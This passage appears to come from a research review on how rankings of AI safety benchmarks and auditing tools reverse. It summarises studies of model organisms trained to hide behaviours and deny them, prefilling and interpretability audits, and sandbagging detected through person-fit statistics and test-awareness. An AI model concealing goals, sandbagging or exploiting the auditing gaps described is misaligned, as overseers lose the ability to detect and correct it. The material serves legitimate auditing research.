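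## Auditing and interpretability tools whose ranking depends on the model examined

A judge that makes more errors on one model than on another can reverse the models' ranking. Rankings of the tools used to examine models can also reverse, because a tool that works well on one target model may be useless on another.

Auditors use these tools to look for unwanted behaviour that a model may hide. Black-box tools control only the model's input text and how the model continues it. With prefilling, for example, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer ("My secret goal is to") and lets the model finish. White-box tools, which include most interpretability tools, read or change the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

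To score a tool, researchers need models whose hidden behaviour they already know. They train an ordinary model to have a hidden behaviour, then check whether an auditor using the tool can find it. The trained model is called a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies used in biology.

### Fifty-six models with known secrets

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters users, another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Each behaviour has four target models, which combine two ways of implanting it with two ways of training the model not to confess:

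- Chat-trained targets learned from 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Document-trained targets learned from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had behaved that way.
- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gave the target examples of not confessing to imitate. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also gave it confessions as examples to avoid, and the KTO targets confessed less often.

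The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one additional tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeded if a language model judged at least one of them to be right. Each combination of target and configuration had 16 runs, for a total of 11,648.

| Tool | Success rate |
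|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat only (the default) | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the chat format, and in user sampling it writes the user's next message instead of its own. The scaffolded versions have a second language model write up to 100 varied prompts and return all the results at once. Petri, an automated auditor, holds test conversations with the target, and the agent could read summaries of 50 of them. Honesty steering, the only white-box tool in the table, shifts the target's activations in a direction associated with honest answers.

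Scaffolding made such a difference partly because the agent used the plain tools badly. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never called it. The table's ranking therefore depends on how Claude Haiku 4.5 uses the tools, and a more capable agent might produce a different order.

### White-box tools help on some targets and hurt on others

The other white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and steering towards confession. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into many features, each ideally representing one concept. The logit lens translates activations from the middle of the model into the words they would produce if they were its final output. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

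On average, the five white-box tools beat chat alone on only one kind of target by more than a point:

| Targets | Average of the white-box tools, compared with chat only |
|---|---|
| Document-trained, SFT | 46.9% against 40.2% (+6.7 points) |
| Chat-trained, SFT | Both about 34%, less than 1 point apart |
| Document-trained, KTO | −3.5 points |
| Chat-trained, KTO | −3.8 points |

Whether white-box tools help overall depends on the mix of targets. Averaged over all four kinds, the gains and losses cancel to within half a point, so the tools appear to make no difference. In a mix of the first and last kinds, they come out ahead only if more than 36% of the targets are of the first kind.

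Chance could explain part of this pattern. Each kind of target has 224 runs with chat only and 1,120 with white-box tools, which gives the 6.7-point gain a standard error of up to 3.6 points. The losses are about as large as their standard errors. The swing from +6.7 to −3.8 is stronger evidence because it is about twice its standard error. But that standard error reflects only variation between runs on these targets, and 14 other behaviours might give a different result.

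How the team tuned the tools may also have contributed. They chose settings such as steering strength by testing on 12 of the SFT targets and none of the KTO ones, which could have made the tools work better on SFT targets. But tuning can't be the whole explanation, because half of those 12 were chat-trained, and white-box tools gained almost nothing on chat-trained SFT targets.

The success of the black-box tools also depends on the target. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained SFT targets and 82.6% on document-trained KTO targets. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of about 31% on the chat-trained targets. This gap makes sense because a model that learned its behaviour from documents is likely to reveal it when continuing a document. On chat-trained KTO targets, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none did better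 by more than 2.1 points.

These KTO figures come from a second set of target models. A fault in the first set's training data made those models invent replies from the user, a problem that appeared in about a fifth of the sampled transcripts. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

### Petri finds one behaviour and misses another

The order of the tools also changes from one behaviour to the next. Each behaviour has four targets and therefore 64 runs per tool:

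| Tool | Defers to users who are wrong | Withholds information to protect animals | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 17 of 64 | 60 of 64 | 77 of 128 |
| Petri summaries | 41 of 64 | 37 of 64 | 78 of 128 |

The two tools score almost the same over both behaviours combined, but each scores much higher than the other on one of them. Petri's conversations run for up to 15 turns, which helps to reveal a model that gives in under pressure, but its standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage and have little to do with animals. Agents that read the summaries also questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with chat alone, so they missed behaviours that a few questions would have revealed.

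A low average can likewise hide a tool's value for one behaviour. Sparse autoencoders helped little on average for any of the four kinds of target, but on one target that was biased against AI regulation, they raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16.

### Tools as examinees

We can read the *AuditBench* results as a response matrix in which the tools are the examinees and the target models are the items. The matrix has 13 rows and 56 columns, and its entries are success rates instead of ones and zeros. The items fall into four groups by training method, much as HarmBench's items fall into standard, contextual and copyright requests.

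As with harness settings and models, a training method can reorder the tools only if it affects some of them more than others, which is a tool-by-training interaction. The white-box results suggest such an interaction, which raises the configural question of whether all 56 targets measure a single trait, general tool quality. A tool may instead have one level of ability on document-trained targets and another on chat-trained ones.

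A factor model can't settle this, because it would have to estimate 56 loadings and 56 intercepts from 13 rows, several of which are variants of the same tool. A variance-components analysis asks for less. Instead of estimating a loading for each target, it estimates how much of the variation comes from each source:

success rate = average + tool + target + tool × training + tool × behaviour + remainder

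The target term is how easy a target is for all tools, so it cancels in comparisons between them. The remainder includes luck.

In the Petri table, the average success rate is 60.5%. The averages for the two tools are 0.4 points above and below this, and those for the two behaviours are 15.2 points above and below. Based on these averages, chat alone should find deference in 44.9% of runs, but it did so in 26.6%, leaving an interaction of 18.4 points between tool and behaviour. Each source's share of the variation is proportional to the square of its effect, so the interaction accounts for 59%, the behaviour for 41% and the tool for less than 0.1%. Sheshadri and colleagues picked these two behaviours to illustrate a contrast, so the shares for the whole benchmark would be less extreme.

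The same analysis shows how far to trust an overall ranking. Let T be the variance between the tools' true averages, B the variance of the tool-by-behaviour interaction, K that of the tool-by-training interaction and R that of the remainder. For a benchmark with 14 behaviours and four kinds of training:

reliability = T / (T + B/14 + K/4 + R/56)

Like omega for a questionnaire, this reliability is 1 when the ranking contains no noise. Suppose the standard deviations are 8 points for tools, 20 for tool-by-behaviour, 6 for tool-by-training and 15 for the remainder. The reliability is then 64 / (64 + 28.6 + 9 + 4), or 0.61. Running every test twice as often would raise it to at most 0.62, while doubling the number of behaviours would raise it to 0.72.

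*AuditBench* includes the success rate of every tool on every target, so anyone could estimate these variances. The estimate for training would be rough because there are only four kinds of training, so it would be safer to also publish a separate ranking for each kind.

### A crossing with a known cause

The reason for the white-box results in *AuditBench* is uncertain. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built the cause of a reversal into the models they examined. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it, using a hidden rule. A third of the models learned to state their true reasons, a third learned to state false ones, and the rest were not trained to give reasons. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the others.

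| What the agent saw besides the ten decisions | True reasons | No training in reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |

Relevance patching is a white-box tool that estimates how much each fact contributed to a model's decision. Asking the model for its reasons scores 2.4 points higher than relevance patching when the stated reasons are true and 5.6 points lower when they are false. Each result is an average over 240 models, with a 90% confidence interval of about ±2 points. The 2.4-point lead could be due to chance, but the 8-point swing between the two conditions is too large for that.

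Both results are correct. The ranking from honest models doesn't apply to a model that may be lying about its reasons, so an auditor needs to consider that possibility before choosing a tool.

Most other white-box tools added little in any column. With the logit lens, sparse autoencoders or a circuit-tracing method, the agent mostly scored within a point or so of its result without them. Zhong and colleagues found that the logit lens scores depended mainly on which fact was being examined, and hardly at all on whether the hidden rule used that fact.

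### Equal behaviour, unequal difficulty

A target that shows its hidden behaviour more often gives an auditor more evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't equalise that frequency across their training methods, so it may explain some of the differences in how hard the targets were to audit.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and, as a control, adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They also made 96 models by distillation, in which a fresh model learns from the answers of one that already has the quirk.

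The training method still mattered a lot. Activation oracles revealed the quirk in 41.1% of tests on the directly trained models but only 16.3% on the distilled ones. Among the distilled models, the rate was 28.9% if the original model had learned from chats and 5.6% if it had learned by direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Retraining the cake models with the data in a different order changed the results much less than switching training methods did. But the cake quirk was hard to find under any method, so its scores had little room to vary.

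No training method was consistently the hardest to audit. Their order of difficulty changed with the quirk, the base model and the tool, and the change with the tool is another tool-by-training interaction. The study can't show which tool is best because it scored some tools by a judge's verdict and others by the probability of relevant words.

### Damage from training

Training a model to have a hidden behaviour can also damage it in other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, tested 80 of the *Pando* models and found that their chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's. In one example, a model trained only to answer yes or no gave no reasons when asked to explain itself. A black-box tool that relies on stated reasons will do badly on such a model, although a real model with a hidden rule would probably give some.

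They retrained these 80 models with DPO, which preserved more of the original abilities. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general knowledge and chat quality had recovered most. Among 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, it also worked better on the less damaged ones, and the correlation between its success and general knowledge was 0.76.

The team then trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have one of three medical biases, based on the patient's sex, age or race, and audited 163 of the resulting models. All three white-box tools helped the auditor find the racial bias, but steering lowered the auditor's average score for the age bias by 0.21 on a five-point scale. Steering therefore ranked above plain black-box auditing for the racial bias and below it for the age bias, though the drop for the age bias was small.

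Two studies suggest that realistic models are not always harder to audit. Szablewski and colleagues tried to make some models more realistic by mixing examples of the quirk into the base model's original training data, and these quirks were usually harder to detect with activation oracles and steering. Wang, Bau and Wallace call a model realistic if it stays close to its base model in ability and style, and found that the logit lens often worked better on such models. The studies used different tools and definitions of realism, and the second finding is only a correlation, so neither shows how realism in general affects a tool's success.

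### Readable features and useful features

Researchers often choose interpretability tools by how easy their output is to understand, hoping this predicts how useful the tools are. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* They built 90 sparse autoencoders across three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity (how few features are active at once).

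The researchers ranked the autoencoders once by interpretability and once by usefulness. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each feature and then use the description to predict which texts would activate the feature. To measure usefulness, they amplified a feature and had a judge rate whether the model brought up the intended concept, followed its instructions and wrote fluently.

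Kendall's tau-b between the interpretability and steering rankings was 0.30. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two autoencoders was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders, which had about 50 active features (0.54). It was negative at about 520 (−0.22) and 820 (−0.05) active features, but with only 15 autoencoders at each level, neither value differs reliably from zero.

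When the researchers selected the features that most changed the model's next word, steering improved by about half and the link with interpretability disappeared. In their outline of the method, they describe this last comparison as between interpretability and the improvement in steering, so interpretability could still be related to the final score.

Choosing different features can also change how sparse autoencoders compare with other methods. On AxBench, an earlier benchmark, they steered models worse than simple alternatives did. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this was partly due to poor labels, since a feature labelled "baseball" that represents something else will fail the test. They relabelled features using tags from posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the best matches. With these features, autoencoders came close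 to AxBench's score for LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a model, though asking the model for the concept still worked better.

This reverses less of the earlier verdict than it seems to. LoRA was scored on AxBench's original concepts and the autoencoders on new ones. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, which suggests that they were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used the same strength for all of them. Their results show that AxBench underrated sparse autoencoders, but a fair comparison with LoRA would need both methods to steer towards the same concepts.

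### Behaviours that nobody implanted

*Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a June 2026 research note from Arcadia Alignment, argues that alignment research needs more natural test models because auditors ultimately want to find behaviours that arose by accident. Retraining doesn't damage all test models equally. Sheshadri and colleagues checked three of their retrained targets and found that these kept 95% of the base model's ability to follow instructions.

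The most direct evidence comes from *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary models. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function in 26 of 30 answers when the inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

An AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and predicted whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour of the model being studied. Activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a tool that describes activations in plain language had all helped in earlier audits of implanted behaviours, but none improved the agent's predictions for either of the two main models. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

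Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this is because narrow training often leaves a trace of the hidden behaviour in the activations even when the prompt is unrelated, so an auditor can look for concepts that don't belong. A natural behaviour usually depends on something in the prompt, and the tools' output seldom connected the two, although it mentioned both. Among the edits that changed the behaviour, the plain-language tool's output explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

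Differences in the task could also explain the contrast with *AuditBench*. There, the agent had to come up with the hidden behaviour itself, so even a vague clue could help, whereas here it already had a hypothesis and only had to judge whether it was true. The researchers also excluded steering, since changing the activations would come close to running the experiment whose result the agent was supposed to predict.

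A tool's success on implanted behaviours is therefore weak evidence that it will find natural ones. Researchers could separate the effect of the behaviour's origin from that of the task by also asking the agent to predict the effects of prompt edits on models with implanted behaviours. If the tools helped with those predictions but still failed on natural behaviours, the difference in task could not explain the gap.

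## What the tests cannot settle with few, related and test-aware models

*AuditBench* has too few tools for a factor model. Rankings of AI models usually have more examinees but also many more items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that human tests tend to have thousands of examinees. Their study has 192 models and is, to their knowledge, the largest psychometric analysis of safety benchmarks.

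### Too few models to estimate the items

A full invariance test of HarmBench across two developers would start by estimating an intercept and a loading for each of the 398 items in each group. That makes 1,592 parameters, but Stewart and colleagues had only 32 models from the two developers. They couldn't have computed the usual chi-square statistic, which needs more examinees than items in every group. Researchers can avoid this problem by averaging the items into a few subscores, such as one for each subject category, but biases in opposite directions then cancel within a subscore, which hides them.

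Discriminations are especially hard to estimate. Suppose an item splits ten models perfectly, so that the five highest on the trait pass and the other five fail. A steeper curve always fits these answers better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. Among thousands of examinees, somebody would break the pattern, but with only ten models and hundreds of items, a few perfect splits will probably occur by luck.

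Fonseca Rivera and colleagues divided their models at random into two halves, fitted the two-parameter curve to each half, and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, these items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, averaged over ten splits. Random halves don't differ systematically, so the loss comes from estimation error. The estimated loadings for two developers' models could therefore differ greatly even if the true loadings were identical.

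The team's remedy is regularisation, which pulls extreme estimates towards typical values unless the data strongly support them. This raised the retained discrimination to 68% on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. The improvement is real, but retention overstates it, because a prior strong enough to give every item the same discrimination would produce 100% retention while providing no information about the items.

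The choice of estimation software also matters. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, compared four estimation tools under 18,000 conditions. They simulated response matrices based on six widely used benchmarks so they could check the estimates against the true parameters. Classical methods were sometimes infeasible on large benchmarks. Methods that did scale sometimes gave unreliable item parameters, and even unreliable rankings, when there were few models or their abilities weren't normally distributed.

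One of the four tools was variational inference, a fast approximation that Stewart and colleagues used on their 81 models. They started each fit from 20 random points, and the predictive accuracy of their two main competing statistical models barely changed from one start to another. This rules out an unlucky starting point, but a different set of 81 models could still have led to different parameters.

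Safety scores are often far from normally distributed because so many models score near the top. Spagliardi and colleagues found that the 67 models scoring above 0.95 on AnthropicRedTeam had trait estimates from 1.19 to 6.06. If the trait were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, fewer than one model in a billion would reach 6.06. They interpret the wide range as a finer ranking of the safest models. But models at the top fail only a handful of items, so their exact positions depend on a few answers and on the shape of the fitted curve.

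Simpler questions need fewer models. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) found 12 models sufficient for stable estimates of item difficulty, using models with widely varying capabilities and running each up to 32 times per item. At a true pass rate of 50%, 32 runs give a success rate with a standard error of about 9 percentage points, whereas a single run can only give 0 or 100%. However, running the same 12 models more times doesn't show how a different model would respond.

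*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* also used a simple DIF analysis, with about 100 models in each language group, that estimated only difficulties and assumed equal discriminations. This assumption is a drawback because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discriminations varied roughly tenfold within every safety benchmark they studied.

Suppose every model's trait falls by 1 unit in Swahili. The logit of passing then falls by 0.5 on an item with a discrimination of 0.5 and by 1.5 on an item with a discrimination of 1.5. Analysts who assume a discrimination of 1 for both items will expect a drop of 1 on each, and will conclude that translation made the first item easier and the second harder, although neither item changed. Some of the DIF reported between languages could have arisen this way, especially since curves with varying discriminations fitted most of that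 study's data better.

### Models that share ancestors

The Mantel-Haenszel test treats each model as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose developers P and Q each have 12 base models, with five fine-tuned versions of each. If one of P's base models misreads an item by chance, its five versions probably misread it too, and the test counts that one error as five independent errors.

Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect:

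1 + ρ × (n − 1)

Here n is the number of models in each cluster of relatives, and ρ is the correlation between relatives' answers to an item after accounting for the trait. With n = 5 and ρ = 0.8, the design effect is 4.2, so each developer's 60 models provide about as much information as 14 unrelated ones. A test meant to flag 5% of fair items would flag about 34%.

The strict cut-off in the HarmBench audit doesn't solve this problem, because Stewart and colleagues derived it from simulated models that answered independently of one another once their trait was fixed. The real models were related, so their chance differences could be larger than those in the simulation.

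Larger collections also contain many related models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested 192 models from 36 developers, but five developers (Alibaba, Mistral, OpenAI, Google and Z.ai) supplied 100 of them. Some of the other developers' models are modified versions of Meta's Llama. Two entries in the catalogue agreed with each other more closely than either agreed with its own earlier answers, so they are probably one model under two names. A random split puts related models in both halves, so the 68% and 76% may overstate how well the item estimates would hold for a new family of models.

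Removing near-duplicate models helps. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, chose 114 models so that no two models' patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more. But raw correlations also depend on how much the items vary in difficulty. Suppose models pass half the items 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Two models whose mistakes are otherwise unrelated will still correlate at 0.64, because both mostly pass the easy items and fail the hard ones. If all the items were equally difficult, the same two models would correlate at 0. A fixed limit of 0.8 can therefore remove unrelated models on one benchmark and keep close relatives on another. It would be better to compare the models' answers after adjusting for their traits and the items' difficulties.

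Another solution is to count families instead of models, but that leaves very few examinees. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters for statistical methods that correct for clustering. Even if each model counts as its own cluster, it puts the false positive rate of a nominal 5% test at 8 to 12% for panels of 11 to 20 models. More testing can't solve this, because there are far fewer than 50 unrelated developers of leading models.

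Some researchers doubt that AI models form a population. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) leaves open what a sample of them would look like. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) warns that an apparent latent capability may be a proxy for scale, such as model size.

This matters less to a buyer choosing among ten models, who wants to know which of the ten is safest and doesn't need a claim about models in general. Stewart and colleagues likewise limit their DIF result to the models on the leaderboard at the time. But the item parameters then also describe only the buyer's ten models, so an item that was fair to all ten may be unfair to the next release.

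### Invariance tests on simulated people

Stewart and colleagues considered going beyond DIF screens to multiple-group IRT, which estimates the items separately for each developer and links the groups through anchor items. They decided against it because nobody had shown that it works with groups of 21 and 11 related models. In support, they cite *Large language model benchmarks as measurement systems* (2026) by Preston Botter, a member of their team, which sets out eight open problems.

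They connect three of the eight problems to their audit. Problem 2 is how to estimate item parameters for each group, choose anchors and calculate the uncertainty when groups are small and related. Problems 1 and 3 concern whether fitted parameters are accurate when models share ancestors and some score levels are rare. This concern is one reason they reduced the judges' five-point scores to passes and fails. They add that their simpler tests are also subject to these problems.

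Their audit therefore didn't test metric or scalar invariance. The larger study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues didn't either, because it fitted each benchmark's items once for all the models together.

In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) did test metric invariance, between real people and simulations of them. For each survey participant, they gave a language model information about that person, such as earlier answers, and had it fill in a personality questionnaire as that person. This produced one "digital twin" per participant, so the sample of twins could be as large as the human survey.

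The questionnaire measures five personality traits, and configural invariance requires its items to fall into the same five clusters for twins as for people. Gemma 4 31B reproduced the clusters regardless of how much information about the person it received. Three other models did so only with some kinds of information, and most of their remaining comparisons reached partial configural invariance, meaning that the clusters matched only after some items were left out. No comparison between people and twins reached metric invariance. More than half of the items had significantly different loadings, which were often higher for the twins, so their answers tended to follow the trait more closely than people's did.

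A second questionnaire gave a similar configural result, but the human answers didn't form five clean clusters either. A mismatch with the theory therefore didn't always indicate a problem with the model.

A safety laboratory could copy this design by giving each of two AI models a thousand personas and recording which harmful requests each persona refuses. That would produce enough rows to compare loadings, but the loadings would describe how refusals vary together across personas, which may differ from how they vary together across models. For example, a persona might make a model more willing to discuss crime in general, while developers' models differ because of specific training on fraud or privacy. Each model's thousand rows would also still represent only one model in a ranking.

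### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects a safety test may refuse more often than it would in ordinary use. If one model does this and another doesn't, their ranking on the test can reverse in ordinary use. An invariance test comparing the two settings would need answers from both, but a benchmark supplies only the answers given during testing.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for signs of such behaviour within a single set of answers, using a person-fit statistic called l_z. Psychometricians use person-fit statistics to find examinees whose answers don't fit their overall score, which can indicate cheating or carelessness. Suppose a model's trait level implies pass rates of 90%, 70%, 30% and 10% on four items. Passing the two easy items and failing the two hard ones has a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.40. The opposite pattern has a probability of 0.1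 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.0009. Both patterns score 50%, but the second is 441 times less likely. l_z measures how far the log of this probability falls below what is normal for an examinee at that level.

The researchers created the suspicious behaviour by using a system prompt, an instruction given before the requests, to tell the model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. They call this sandbagging, a term that more often means deliberately underperforming. The models then answered 196 of HarmBench's standard requests. The prompt had three versions (plain, with a persona, or with an incentive), and each could apply to every request, only to requests in the model's weakest harm category, or only to requests containing a trigger phrase.

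| Where the model became more cautious | Plain prompt | Persona | Incentive | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its weakest category | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
| Requests with a trigger phrase | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97% |
| Every request | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% |

*Runs flagged by the person-fit statistic*

The threshold was set so that the statistic also flagged 10% of 171 models running without these prompts. At that threshold, the statistic caught at least 80% of selective sandbagging with every version of the prompt, although the lowest figure comes from only ten runs. Even at the average detection rate of 93%, a flag alone would not establish that a model was sandbagging. If five of 100 models sandbagged selectively, an auditor would catch about five of them and wrongly flag nine or ten others.

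Sandbagging on every request mostly escaped detection because it looks like a higher level of the trait, which is the identification problem again. The researchers therefore also compared the model's trait estimate on 40 items with its historical estimate. This flagged 84% of the runs with uniform sandbagging, and the two checks together caught 94 to 97% of runs of every kind. But the comparison works only if the historical estimate is based on honest answers, and no such estimate exists for a model that has recognised every test since its release.

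These detection rates probably don't apply to models that sandbag without being told to. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that prompted cases may be easier to catch than a scheming model that varies its answers more cleverly, and they didn't test models trained to evade detection. The design of the prompts may also have made detection easier, because a model that suddenly refuses everything in its weakest category produces the kind of odd pattern that person-fit statistics are designed to detect. A model that has to recognise a test by itself may do so mainly on the bluntest requests. Most models refuse those anyway, so extra refusals there would fit the expected pattern and barely change the statistic.

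An honest model can also have a low l_z. The statistic assumes a single trait, so if fraud and privacy are separate traits, the answers of a model that is strict on one and lax on the other will fit poorly.

### Whether a ranking needs exact invariance

Exact invariance is so rare in surveys that some researchers question whether it should be required. They object to equality constraints in general, not only to the "strict" level, which requires equal error variances. Didenko and colleagues describe the dispute. Welzel and co-authors argue that the requirement is excessive for comparing countries, and their article's title calls non-invariance an "overstated problem". Meuleman and co-authors reply that ignoring violations distorts the conclusions. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving human tests to AI, takes the stricter view that invariance is necessary for valid comparisons between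 populations.

Welzel has a stake in the question, having created an index of "emancipative values". According to another analysis cited in *GYROval*, that index isn't invariant across countries. This doesn't make the argument wrong, because a failed invariance test can have a harmless cause, such as a ceiling effect. If nearly everyone in one group passes an item, scores on it can't vary much in that group and its loading in a linear model shrinks, even if everyone understands the item the same way.

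*GYROval* seems to support the more relaxed view. It asks models to choose between two legitimate courses of action and counts how often they choose the more secular or more emancipative one. When the topic, role, language or temperature changed, the 20 models' scores sometimes shifted by more than 20% of the scale, but their rank order stayed broadly the same. Didenko and colleagues conclude that a benchmark can rank models reliably even when its absolute scores are unstable.

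This holds for changes that affect all the models alike, but a bias that affects one model in every condition also gives a stable ranking. In *GYROval*, the order of the two options was fixed in the main runs, and the option that counts towards the score came second in 129 of the 141 items where the researchers could identify it automatically. Suppose two models would both score 50% on content alone, but one of them picks the second option regardless of content on a tenth of the items. If the same proportion holds throughout, that model scores about 54%. It will score higher than the other in every topic, language and role, although the two have the same values. A pilot study found no substantial order effects, but Didenko and colleagues acknowledge that its surviving records don't show whether it could have detected small differences between models.

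Meuleman's side has the better argument about ranking individual models when the scores are close and the models come from different developers. A 4-point bias in one model's favour doesn't shrink as the benchmark grows, and it is enough to reverse a near tie. The relaxed view is reasonable for large gaps and for changes of regime that shift every model by about the same amount.

Researchers who compare countries can also defend an imperfect index by showing that it predicts something outside the survey, such as how people vote or what laws they pass. Safety scores rarely have this support. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues write that using the scores for consequential claims requires evidence that they predict behaviour elsewhere, and that the field has barely begun to collect it.

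## What evaluators would have to report

Evaluators could publish enough information for readers to notice when a ranking is fragile, even though they can't yet show that safety scores predict behaviour outside the benchmark. Each of the six cases needs a different disclosure, and near ties need an additional one.

| Case | Source of the reversal | What to disclose | What a reader could then check |
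|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench across developers | The mix of item types, and possibly unfair items | Item-level responses and a score for each item type | Rank the models on each type, and run the Mantel-Haenszel test |
| Model families and languages | Items that favour one family, and models that are less safe in some languages | Item-level responses for every model and a score for each language | Rescore on the least biased items, and rank the models within each language |
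| Agent benchmarks | Different constructs, or an inverted scale | A separate score for each construct, the direction of each scale and some transcripts | See whether one model leads on every construct, and read the transcripts behind odd scores |
| Harness settings | Templates and scoring methods that affect models unequally | Full settings, and the ranking under each setting in a stated range | Count the settings in which each model leads |
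| Judges | Error rates that differ between models | The judge's error rates for each model, from human labels | Correct each score and rank the models again |
| Auditing tools | Tools that suit only some target models | Results for each group of target models | Rank the tools within each group |
| Near ties in any case | Chance | The uncertainty on each pairwise order | See whether the interval for the difference includes zero |

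### Item-level responses

Publishing the response matrix would help most, because readers can use it to score each item type, test for DIF and compute an interval for the difference between two models without rerunning any model. Stewart and colleagues could audit HarmBench because HELM Safety publishes the judges' scores for every item and names the exact versions of both judges. They think their tests take little enough compute and time to run on any new model.

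HELM Safety therefore already meets the requirement in the first row of the table, although its headline score is still an average over five datasets. It does less well on judges and harness settings. Readers can compare the two judges on each developer's models, but finding mistakes that both judges make requires human labels. Scores from HELM's own harness also can't show whether another harness would give the same ranking of models.

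Many evaluators publish much less. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) propose a common file format for evaluation results and have collected more than 200,000 results in it. Each record has fields for who ran the test, whether that was the model's developer, which service ran the model, and settings such as temperature. It also shows whether a higher or lower score is better, which could prevent the kind of mistake that may have reversed AgentDojo's scale. An optional second file holds the prompts, answers and scores for individual items.

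The second file can reveal faults that don't show up in a list of settings. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the results with the official ones item by item. On one benchmark, both runs followed the same HELM recipe but had no items in common, because the data-processing software had put the rows in a different order. On another, the official answers from the model Pythia were empty and scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores.

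A common format can't supply details that nobody recorded. On average across the collection's 31 source formats, only 23% of records give the temperature and 27% give the platform that ran the model.

Publishing items also lets developers train on them, deliberately or by accident. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. NIST, the US standards agency, has launched a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme will start with models that handle images as well as text.

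Most of the checks in the table don't need the wording of the items, though. An evaluator could publish the response matrix with only a number, type and language for each item, such as "item 217, privacy, Swahili". Readers could still run the Mantel-Haenszel test and calculate intervals, but they couldn't spot a mistranslated request or a wrong verdict. To let readers look for such errors, the evaluator could also publish a random tenth of the items in full and replace them in the next version. If 10% of the items in a 300-item benchmark were faulty, a sample of 30 would include at least one faulty item about 96% of the time.

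### Rankings over a range of settings

Li and colleagues propose a disclosure form called the GRID card, which an evaluator would fill in for each model on each benchmark. It has six entries:

1. The value of every harness setting, with a code that identifies the exact model weights.
2. The score under those settings.
3. The lowest, average and highest scores over a named range of settings.
4. How often the model's pass or fail verdict changes within that range, for a given pass mark.
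5. How well the rankings of a stated list of models agree across the range.
6. What the evaluator did not vary, such as the items or the size of the model.

Their own data show what a card for Mistral-7B on TruthfulQA would contain. The scores run from 37.3% to 69.5%, with an average of 51.9%. At a pass mark of 50%, the model passes under 24 of the 48 settings. Kendall's tau between the rankings from any two settings averages 0.05, so the three models' ranking under one setting is almost useless for predicting their ranking under another.

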